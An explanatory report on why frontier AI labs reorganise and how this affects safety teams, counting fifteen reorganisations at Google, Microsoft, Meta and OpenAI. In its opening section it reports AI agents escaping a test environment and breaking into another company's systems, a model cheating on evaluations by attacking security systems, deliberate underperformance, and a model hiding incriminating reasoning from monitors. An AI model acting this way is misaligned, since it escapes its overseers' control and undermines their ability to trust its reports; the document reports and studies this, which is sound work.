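# Why frontier AI labs reorganise so often, and what it does to their safety work

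## What are the parts of a frontier AI lab, and where does safety work sit?

In September 2026 Google moved about 90 people who test its AI models for risk out of Google DeepMind, the lab that builds them, and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some of the 90 feared losing access to the model developers' work, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Blueprint for Free Speech in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that the change would strengthen its responsibility teams' contribution to model safety.

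A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, while Google DeepMind is a unit of a much larger one. All three employ people to find out what harm a model could do and to prevent it. A reorganisation changes which teams exist, who is in them or whom they report to. Frontier labs reorganise often, and the effect on a safety team depends largely on which other parts of the lab the team needs to do its work.

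### Research, product and infrastructure units

Research units design and train the models. Infrastructure units run the machines, networks and software used for training. They also allocate compute, the processor time each team gets for training and testing. Product units turn trained models into something people can use. At OpenAI, the product side covers the chatbot ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and a web browser. The company's president, Greg Brockman, took charge of all three in 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*.

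Managers decide where the borders between these units fall. In *Building for our AI future*, a 2024 note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained that he was moving all of the company's model building into DeepMind so that the compute-heavy work would happen in one place and product divisions would have a single point of access to models.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, passed through all three kinds of unit. Researchers first pre-train such a model to predict text, using a vast collection of writing. They then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards the better attempts. Astra was still in training in July 2026, when agents running on other OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports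 that the company then paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems, tightened network controls and widened its monitoring. Larger reinforcement-learning runs for later versions of Astra stayed paused longer, and OpenAI did not restart a big one until August 28.

An early assessment during Astra's development suggested that the model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical, and further tests confirmed this. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes two further internal measures. OpenAI encrypts checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it.

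Safety work also extended to the products. Monitoring software checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and stops a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action, but in outside software that connects directly to the model, the task ends. Someone has to build this handling into each product. Safety staff therefore had work to do from the training data to the user interface, and they needed people in other units to cooperate on much of it.

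### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to make models do what people intend, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For Astra, this work ranged from choosing pre-training data to grading more carefully during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the result by giving models very hard hacking exercises and leaving the surrounding security systems open to attack, so that a model could cheat by attacking those systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried it in none. The setting was simulated, though, and OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers told it to.

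Dangerous-capability testing measures what a model can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Google's 90 people do comparable work on nuclear, biological and chemical risks.

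Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from using a capable model to do harm. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous requests and answers) and limits on who gets access. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 describes selling one model in two forms. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones.

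Research on social effects examines how models affect their users and society at large. The team that Google moved also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological impact. Such research can lead to a formal test. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company drew on its research into AI manipulation to add a danger threshold for models that could systematically manipulate users.

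Information security protects the lab's own systems, above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) classes security as "containment" measures and misuse safeguards as "deployment" measures. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the lab's filters, so even good misuse safeguards are little use without good security. The two fields overlap when the threat is the model itself, since containment also has to stop a model from copying itself out of the lab. They can still have different bosses. In March 2026 OpenAI put safety under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a thin source that cites the news site The Information.

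### Where the teams sit and what they need

OpenAI keeps its safety teams close to research, and since July 2026 they have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Google has spread the work more widely. In 2024 Pichai moved some responsible-AI teams into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and had recently moved others into a central Trust and Safety team that serves the whole company. Legal and policy departments also hold part of the work. Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue* lists legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams under Lue, a DeepMind vice president.

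Wherever they sit, these teams need early access to models, and often to versions the public never sees. For example, OpenAI's 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol came from running the model without its production safeguards. Testers also need to know what the developers are working on. Google's staff worried that if they knew less about this, they would struggle to ask the right research questions.

Safety teams need compute, which they draw from the same pool as the rest of the lab. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal programming tasks to compare Astra's conduct with its predecessor's, and it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which it says takes significant compute. Safety teams also need unusual kinds of staff. Google DeepMind's careers page mentions policy experts and philosophers alongside researchers, and testing Astra required people who can judge an attack on a hardened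 operating system.

A finding changes little unless it reaches the people who decide whether to release, delay or restrict a model. At Google, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but that the company's leaders can decide without it and the board can overrule those leaders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and must also ensure that safety work gets enough resources.

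Knowledge of past work is easier to overlook. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure the old vulnerabilities had not returned. A lab can do this only if someone has kept the attacks and remembers how to run them.

Finally, staff must be free to report bad news. OpenAI published some in its release-day summary for Astra, reporting that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Labs differ in how they protect the person who reports such news. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting, no retaliation and a route to the board in its published rules, and Stelling and colleagues scored those protections at 90%. They gave OpenAI 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its rules but did not promise not to retaliate.

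### Forms of reorganisation

A reorganisation can take several forms, and a single announcement often combines them.

- Merging puts two or more teams under one head. In April 2023 Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- Splitting breaks one team into parts. Early in 2024 Google did this to the small team that checked internal projects against its AI principles, according to the Wired article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.
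- Moving transfers a team to another part of the company. Later in 2024 the team behind the Gemini chatbot went to DeepMind; Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind* gives Pichai's reason, which was faster feedback between model builders and the app.
- Dissolving ends a team as a unit, whether its members leave or join other teams. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and reassigned the members, wrote Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.
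- Changing a reporting line leaves the team intact but alters the chain of managers above it, who set its priorities, budget and staffing. Glaese's appointment over OpenAI's safety teams is an example, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes from a memo that Wired had seen.

Outsiders cannot always tell which of these has happened. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

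A lab can change its legal form without changing any employee's team or manager. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and left a non-profit foundation in control of it. A conversion like that changes who owns the company and what duties its directors have, and to whom. A lab can also reorganise its staff without changing its legal form, as Google did when it moved 90 people.

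### System cards and safety frameworks

Outsiders learn most of what they know about how a lab handles risk from two kinds of published document. One is the system card, or model card, a report released with a model that describes the tests it went through and the problems they revealed. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. An earlier card from Anthropic, for Mythos 5, covers child safety, the model's resistance to malicious attacks when it acts as an agent, and its alignment. Labs also revise the cards after release. The card for GPT-6 Astra records updated alignment tests on September 22 and a new appendix on September 29, weeks after the model went on sale (OpenAI, 2026).

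A safety framework is more general. It is a company's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The core rule of each is that if tests show a model has reached a certain capability, certain protections must be in place before work goes further. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said of Google's version in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that at a critical level without the right mitigations, "we would not be launching".

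Frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal weight. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

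The frameworks leave a lot unspecified. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They assessed only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Only Microsoft clearly named the executives who own each risk, no company had a central office that coordinates all of its risk management, and DeepMind's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. When a framework is that vague about who does the work, the company can move or dissolve a safety team without changing the text.

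## How often have the labs reorganised their research, product and infrastructure units?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reorganised their AI research, product and infrastructure units at least 15 times between the start of 2023 and early December 2026, or about once per company per year. The true number is higher, since outsiders learn only of changes that a company announces or a reporter uncovers.

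The total also depends on what counts as an event. This count includes each time a company created, merged, split, moved or dissolved a unit working on AI, restaffed such units on a large scale, or put one under a different executive. Each change must have a company statement, a news report or a named insider as its source. Changes that a company announced on the same day count as one event. Hires, resignations and new job titles count only if they put a unit under a different executive. The count excludes plans that a company dropped, changes of legal form and moves that affected only safety staff.

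### Google

At the start of 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two leading AI research groups. Brain was part of Google Research, where staff had invented the transformer, the network design behind current chatbots. DeepMind was a separate unit in London. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that colleagues typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. Alphabet had begun to treat DeepMind's costs as corporate costs, instead of listing them among its more speculative ventures, before it merged the two groups that April.

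The merger also changed who led the rest of Google's research. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that James Manyika, who already led a group called Tech & Society, would take over Google Research. Jeff Dean, until then the head of Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Pichai called this an "elevated role", but two people who spoke anonymously to Alba and Love said that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second would mean that those teams had a new boss.

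Google Research shrank again a year later. In an April 2024 note, Pichai announced that its remaining model builders were moving to DeepMind, and that the researchers working on computational photography and on-device intelligence were joining Platforms & Devices, a new division for Android, Chrome and Google's hardware. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computing), foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. Pichai also wrote that Google had unified its machine-learning infrastructure and developer teams during the previous year.

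In October 2024 the Gemini app team moved from Knowledge & Information, the division that runs search, advertising, maps and shopping, to DeepMind, which builds Google's models. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) also announced that the Google Assistant teams working on devices and the home would move to Platforms & Devices, and that Nick Fox would become head of Knowledge & Information.

Google next gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the new title of chief AI architect and had him report directly to Pichai, according to a June 2025 memo described in Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. Reuters named no team that moved with the title, so this promotion is not among the 15 events.

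In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily charge of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over and now runs Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis's message to employees. The Gemini app team has therefore had three different top executives below Pichai in less than two years.

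A handover can begin before its official date. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", and Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the announcement as formalising a shift that had already begun. Staff may already have been taking daily instructions from Kavukcuoglu for months.

Dean left Google that same day to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went too. Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The count excludes departures like these, though losing Shazeer may have mattered more to his colleagues than any new reporting line.

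### Microsoft

Microsoft has divided its AI work between a research organisation and a product organisation, and has changed the split several times. In October 2023 it founded a lab called AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research, according to the lab's web page.

Five months later Microsoft created a new division, Microsoft AI, and hired Mustafa Suleyman to run it. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and then a start-up, Inflection. The search engine Bing, the browser Edge and the assistant Copilot moved to the new division with their manager, Mikhail Parakhin, who had reported to the head of Experiences & Devices. Parakhin had also been responsible for Windows, but Microsoft did not say in its announcement where Windows would go. Bowden asked in *DeepMind co-founder joins Microsoft to lead Copilot development* who now ran it.

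Microsoft reorganised its Copilot teams again in March 2026. It merged the consumer and business teams and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the product experience, reporting to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Suleyman kept the job of building models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. Microsoft's own large models, first shown in August 2025, had so far fallen short of competitors'.

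Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* describes the same event as a split, because Microsoft divided the work into four areas: the Copilot experience, the platform beneath it, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Both descriptions are fair, since the company merged two sets of teams and then divided the combined work. This is one reason to count announcements rather than rely on whether headlines call them mergers or splits.

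#### John Langford's account of AI Frontiers

In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers out of Microsoft Research and into Microsoft AI. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who had helped found the lab, left the company and explained why in a blog post, *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). The post is a signed, first-hand account, which is unusual in this record.

Langford and several colleagues had set up the lab after the release of ChatGPT because they thought that individual researchers could no longer compete. One person with a clever idea would finish late, and could not build strong enough comparison models to show that the idea worked. AI Frontiers organised about 50 people into joint projects. Compute was often severely short. Much of the lab worked on agents, including AutoGen, a system for coordinating several of them, and Fara, a model that operates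 a computer. Langford and others in New York worked on more basic changes to how models learn:

- Next Latent, a training objective intended to help models extrapolate;
- Dion3, an improved version of Muon, which is a method for adjusting a model's weights during training;
- the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which uses recursion to get more out of a model of a given size.

Langford concedes that the transfer could make sense on the surface, since it brought together two AI groups that were each ahead of the other in some areas. But by this account, Microsoft AI's leaders, who had come from Inflection, believed in making models larger and feeding them more and better data. "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research," Langford wrote. Langford could not get Microsoft AI to use new methods, or even seriously consider them, and saw plenty of evidence that the division did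 not want the transferred group.

The possible loss is clearest in the Full Bandwidth Transformer. Langford cites experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant might perform like a model twice its size, which could roughly halve the cost of training and running a model. The lab's own paper has a more modest result. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models with a billion parameters matched or nearly matched ordinary transformers trained on about 50% more text. A billion parameters is small for a language model, and gains at that size do not always carry over to larger ones. Still, a company spending billions on computing would have reason to test whether these gains do.

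On September 14, Microsoft Research updated AI Frontiers' page to say that the lab was now part of Microsoft AI, where it would pursue the "same goal" of research on agents and models. Mint found that Microsoft had not publicly responded to Langford's criticisms. Langford writes that all the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion, but EconoTimes notes that the page lists Ece Kamar as the lab's director.

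The two versions may describe different parts of the lab. Agents are close to what Microsoft AI sells, so work on them had a better chance of surviving the move than the New York group's research on training methods. Langford's disappointment may also affect his account, and two months is too soon to judge what the transferred researchers will produce. Microsoft AI was open to at least some researchers, and in March it had hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

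Microsoft lost a founder who wanted to develop the lab's methods further, and possibly several more, though the methods remain available because the lab published them. Other researchers had also benefited from AI Frontiers' code, which was open by default to all of Microsoft Research and included a working system for pre-training small models. Langford knew of at least four efforts within Microsoft to build such a system, and the other three were not shared in that way. The group will offer no internships in the coming year. The lab had also done safety research and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) on agents, so the transfer, which Microsoft presented as a research move, also moved some safety work.

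### Meta

In the summer of 2025 Meta restructured its AI operations and created a Superintelligence Lab under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In March 2026 it added another organisation alongside the lab. *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, an article in The Decoder that draws on a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, describes two new teams under Maher Saba, a vice president from Meta's headset division. One team builds interfaces and tools, and the other handles tasks, data collection and evaluations. Each manager may oversee up to 50 people.

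Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, while Wang runs the lab. Some of the people who test Meta's models and produce training data therefore work in one organisation, and many of those who train the models work in another. The two organisations are supposed to work together on what Saba called a "data engine" in a memo, meant to improve the models.

Within months, Meta laid off about 8,000 employees and reassigned another 7,000 to AI teams, according to *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026). The article appeared in a small outlet, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are right, Meta moved 140 times as many people as Microsoft did when it transferred AI Frontiers, though each change counts as a single event.

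Meta had considered going further. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, August 2026) describes a plan that would have cut thousands more jobs. The company reportedly dropped it because the AI was not good enough. The count excludes this plan, although a plan of that size can unsettle staff even if nobody moves.

The count of three events is certainly too low for Meta. The company had an AI research laboratory, FAIR, and a generative AI group before it created the Superintelligence Lab. The count leaves out changes to those two units and any division of the new lab into smaller groups.

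### OpenAI

OpenAI has closed its robotics team twice. The first team dated from the company's early years and ended in 2020. OpenAI formed another in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 and said it would develop its own AI. OpenAI dissolved the second team in November 2026, as first reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

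OpenAI dissolved its standalone robotics team but kept the staff. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that the robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware teams joined the product organisation under Greg Brockman. OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was meant to speed up robotics, not end it. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company has a humanoid robot project, and chief executive Sam Altman reportedly wants to show a robot in public in 2027.

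The decision came after OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week. A Fortune reporter found the stand empty and some of the team's former members drawing crowds elsewhere at the conference.

Brockman's organisation had already taken in ChatGPT, Codex and the browser that year. The safety teams were also under research, so by the end of 2026 much of OpenAI's technical staff reported up to either Chen or Brockman.

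The count excludes Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because neither Infobae nor Ryan explains what happened to the people who built it. Infobae lists Sora among the projects that OpenAI abandoned to free up compute, while Ryan writes only that the company scaled it back.

### All 15 events

The table gives the events in order of date, as far as the dates are known.

| Date | Company | What moved or changed | From | To |
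|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google | Brain research team | Google Research | Google DeepMind, after a merger with DeepMind |
| Between April 2023 and April 2024 | Google | Machine-learning infrastructure and developer teams | Separate teams | One combined organisation |
| October 2023 | Microsoft | AI Frontiers | New lab | Microsoft Research |
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Bing, Edge and Copilot | Experiences & Devices | Microsoft AI, a new division |
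| April 2024 | Google | Remaining model-building teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Robotics team | None since 2020 | New team |
| October 2024 | Google | Gemini app team | Knowledge & Information | Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2025 | Meta | AI operations | Earlier AI structure | Superintelligence Lab under Wang |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | Consumer and business Copilot teams | Separate teams | One organisation, with its leaders reporting to Nadella |
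| March 2026 | Meta | Applied AI engineering | New organisation | Chief technology officer |
| By June 2026 | Meta | About 7,000 employees | Other work | AI teams |
| 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex and browser teams | Separate product teams | Brockman |
| August 2026 | Google | Daily charge of Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu |
| September 2026 | Microsoft | AI Frontiers | Microsoft Research | Microsoft AI |
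| November 2026 | OpenAI | Robotics team | Its own unit | Research under Chen, product under Brockman |

The total depends on what counts as a reorganisation. Counting each transfer separately would nearly double Google's figure of five, because its announcements often bundle several. Excluding changes of leader would remove the August 2026 handover at DeepMind.

### The directions that recur

Labs have tended to move model research into the unit that builds their main models. Google did this with Brain in 2023 and with its remaining model builders in 2024, Microsoft with AI Frontiers, and OpenAI with its robotics researchers. These specialised or exploratory groups stopped being separate and joined larger organisations with their own priorities. Meta's changes fit this pattern less well, because it set up its applied engineering organisation outside the Superintelligence Lab.

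Labs have sometimes moved product teams closer to the model builders and sometimes separated them. Google moved the Gemini app into DeepMind and left it there when Kavukcuoglu took over. Microsoft put Copilot under Suleyman in 2024, then took it away two years later so that he could concentrate on models. OpenAI keeps research and product under different executives, and when it broke up the robotics team, it split the staff between research and product.

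Chief executives have also taken more of this work directly under themselves. Kavukcuoglu began reporting directly to Pichai in 2025, a year before taking charge of DeepMind. At Microsoft, Suleyman, Andreou and the three executives who run the Copilot platform and the Microsoft 365 apps all report to Nadella. Meta's applied engineering group is an exception, because Saba reports to Bosworth, who reports to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

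Several of the new arrangements lasted less than three years. Copilot spent two years in Suleyman's division, AI Frontiers spent just under three in Microsoft Research, and OpenAI's second robotics team lasted between two and three. Google, however, has not reversed its merger of Brain and DeepMind, although the combined lab has gained teams and changed its leader.

### Why the counts do not rank the companies

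Google has the most events in the table, and all five appear in staff messages that Google published. A company that kept such messages private could make the same changes and appear to reorganise much less often. News of Meta's and OpenAI's changes depended more on reporters, who give the most attention to companies their readers already follow.

A reorganisation can easily escape notice. Microsoft disclosed the transfer of its AI Frontiers lab in September, in a few lines on the lab's page. EconoTimes covered it in mid-November, after Langford's blog post. If Langford had been less prominent, or had left quietly, few people outside Microsoft would have known that the move was contentious.

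The table has no rows for Amazon, Elon Musk's company xAI, Anthropic or Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model-building team, so the count is incomplete and doesn't show that these organisations were more stable. The count also depends on company size, because Google and Microsoft have many divisions between which they can move an AI team, while a younger company that mostly builds models has fewer. A reorganisation that would move a team between divisions at Google might only change its manager at Anthropic, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about that.

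Seven of the 15 events in the table date from 2026 and one from 2025. Part of that difference may be a real increase, but it is not enough to show a trend, because press interest in the labs was intense in 2026 and the table omits some of Meta's earlier changes.

Infrastructure reorganisations are probably the most undercounted of the three kinds. Only one event in the table is mainly about infrastructure, and it is known because Pichai mentioned it in passing in a long note about other things. He claimed "smarter compute allocation" as one of its benefits. A change in who allocates compute can affect safety work even if no safety team moves.

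## Why do the labs reorganise so often?

The best-supported reason is pressure from rivals. When a lab falls behind, its executives move teams, leaders and compute in the hope of catching up. They rarely describe it that way, and tend to talk about what the reorganisation will make possible, while staff tend to point to what had gone wrong.

### Falling behind a rival

The change of leadership at Google DeepMind in August 2026 is the best-documented case. Google had unveiled its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May and promised it for June, but was still testing it in August. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to prioritise coding. One engineer said Google's solution when something is badly underperforming is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of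 compute and priorities". The engineer, who spoke anonymously, said only that the trouble with Gemini might have sped up a shift of power that was already under way.

Pichai and Hassabis both told staff that the business was in a strong position, though Pichai added that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Hassabis said he wanted time for "the big picture" because human-level AI seemed close. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* points out that Google did not attribute the change to late models. But the Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a Reuters report that draws on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, ties the change to Google's effort to catch up.

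The staff's version explains the timing better, but it doesn't explain why Google promoted Kavukcuoglu. Five of Reuters' sources said that he had already overseen model development for more than a year, so he was in charge when Gemini fell behind.

Rivals had prompted earlier changes too. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and merged Brain with DeepMind the following April. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 won acclaim, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo. OpenAI then concentrated on ChatGPT and wound down several projects that did not involve language models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026).

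### Getting research into products

Kavukcuoglu's links with the rest of Google may explain his promotion better than Gemini's record does. He had worked more closely than Hassabis with Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses. A source told Reuters that Cloud's senior leaders welcomed the appointment because they expected Gemini to become more product-oriented (Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*).

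OpenAI's Mark Chen defends keeping research close to products on scientific grounds, telling the Financial Times that real-world deployment "strengthens the company's science by speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor". This is plausible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, whose complaints reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, but less so for research that has no product yet.

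Some DeepMind staff worried about that kind of research. Three sources told Reuters that people who reported to Dean and certain other senior figures had been unusually free to pursue work unrelated to training Gemini, and that when those leaders left, Google did not immediately tell their staff what would happen to that work. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

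### Deciding who gets the chips

When two teams want the same chips, the lowest-ranking manager who oversees both can decide which team gets them. Moving a team under a new boss therefore changes who decides how much compute it gets, even if nobody mentions compute in the announcement.

Google makes its own AI chips but has too few for everything it wants to do. Two of Reuters' sources said this shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. Google declined to comment on those claims. The Business Times reported that Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. Pichai had told analysts in July that the company would keep building infrastructure to relieve the shortage. That would reduce the need to ration chips by reorganising.

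A lab can also redirect compute without moving anyone. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has no executive title, but one source said that he had used his influence to direct resources towards AI that can improve itself. At OpenAI, researchers who did not work on language models had funding requests refused or cut. It is therefore hard to isolate compute as a cause of reorganisations. A new allocation often comes with a reorganisation, but the lab might have made the same allocation without one.

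### Replacing and keeping senior staff

Some reorganisations begin when a senior job becomes vacant. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to special projects and two other executives went on medical leave, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported. One of the two was Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products. Brockman filled in for Simo and took the job permanently in May. Simo gave up full-time work in July, and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, announced in August that she was leaving after about eight months. Parekh (2026), relaying an article in The Verge, writes in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* that Brockman's responsibilities grew with every departure.

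Illness and resignations thus shaped much of OpenAI's structure in 2026, but not all of it. OpenAI said that Simo had helped plan the May reorganisation while on leave, so Brockman was probably carrying out an existing plan.

There is less evidence that labs reorganise to keep people. One DeepMind engineer told Fortune that Google used large bonuses to do that. A new post can persuade someone to stay, and becoming chair may have helped to keep Hassabis at Google, but Pichai wrote that the two had been discussing such a role for a long time. Reorganising can also drive people away, as when Microsoft transferred AI Frontiers and lost Langford.

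### Preparing for a share listing

OpenAI and its staff largely agree on this reason. The Decoder reported that the company merged its product teams in May partly to simplify its range before a possible share listing. Simo had already told staff that OpenAI could not afford to be "distracted by side quests", and the company later closed its video generator, Sora, according to Mint's *OpenAI gives Greg Brockman more control in massive shake-up*.

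*万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) that relays Financial Times reporting, reports that OpenAI said its recent executive departures were part of streamlining before its IPO. Staff quoted in the article accept that the IPO matters, but some thought the repeated changes exposed poor internal governance at a company seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

By December, Brockman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI's "north star" was "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that comes sooner. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the memo came as reports suggested sales growth had stalled. This goal will make it easier for managers to defend a team whose work sells this year than one whose work may sell in five years. OpenAI's planned IPO cannot explain the changes at Google,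 Microsoft and Meta, which have been publicly traded for years.

### Growth and general models

OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, published by The Information. A lab of 50 people has 1,225 possible pairs of colleagues, while a company of 4,500 has about 10 million. As a company grows, its managers have to decide which people need to work together, and a grouping that suited a smaller company may stop working.

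Growth, however, is the reason with the weakest evidence. It should lead large teams to split, but OpenAI spent much of 2026 merging them. The Financial Times had counted nearly six restructurings there by mid-August, and OpenAI replied that it moves at an unusual pace and is not afraid to change its structure.

Changes in the models explain the mergers better. OpenAI used to run ChatGPT, Codex and the interface it sells to developers as largely separate businesses, each with its own leader and plans. *OpenAI Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Developer API Under Co-Founder Brockman* (Tech Times, 2026) reports Brockman's argument for merging them, which is that the products were already converging. Once one model can hold a conversation, write code and use a browser, three teams will build many of the same things. The same reasoning applies to robotics, if OpenAI expects a general model to control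 a robot better than a specialised one. But a company can also cite convergence to justify closing a project it no longer wants to pay for. A team's budget in its last months would show which explanation was right.

### Specialisation and coordination

These reasons explain particular reorganisations better than they explain why the labs reorganise so often. Companies in other industries also reorganise frequently. Managers have long treated reorganisation as their "tool of choice", as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Limits of Structural Change* puts it. *Seeds of change* (Raveendran, 2020) reports that LG Electronics reorganised nine times between 2002 and 2012, and Nokia eight times.

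Those two reorganised more often than most. Raveendran studied 34 makers of mobile phones from 1983 to 2008 and found 102 reorganisations in about 405 company-years, or one every four years per company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have averaged about one a year, but Raveendran counted only changes to top-level business units, and many of the labs' changes would not qualify.

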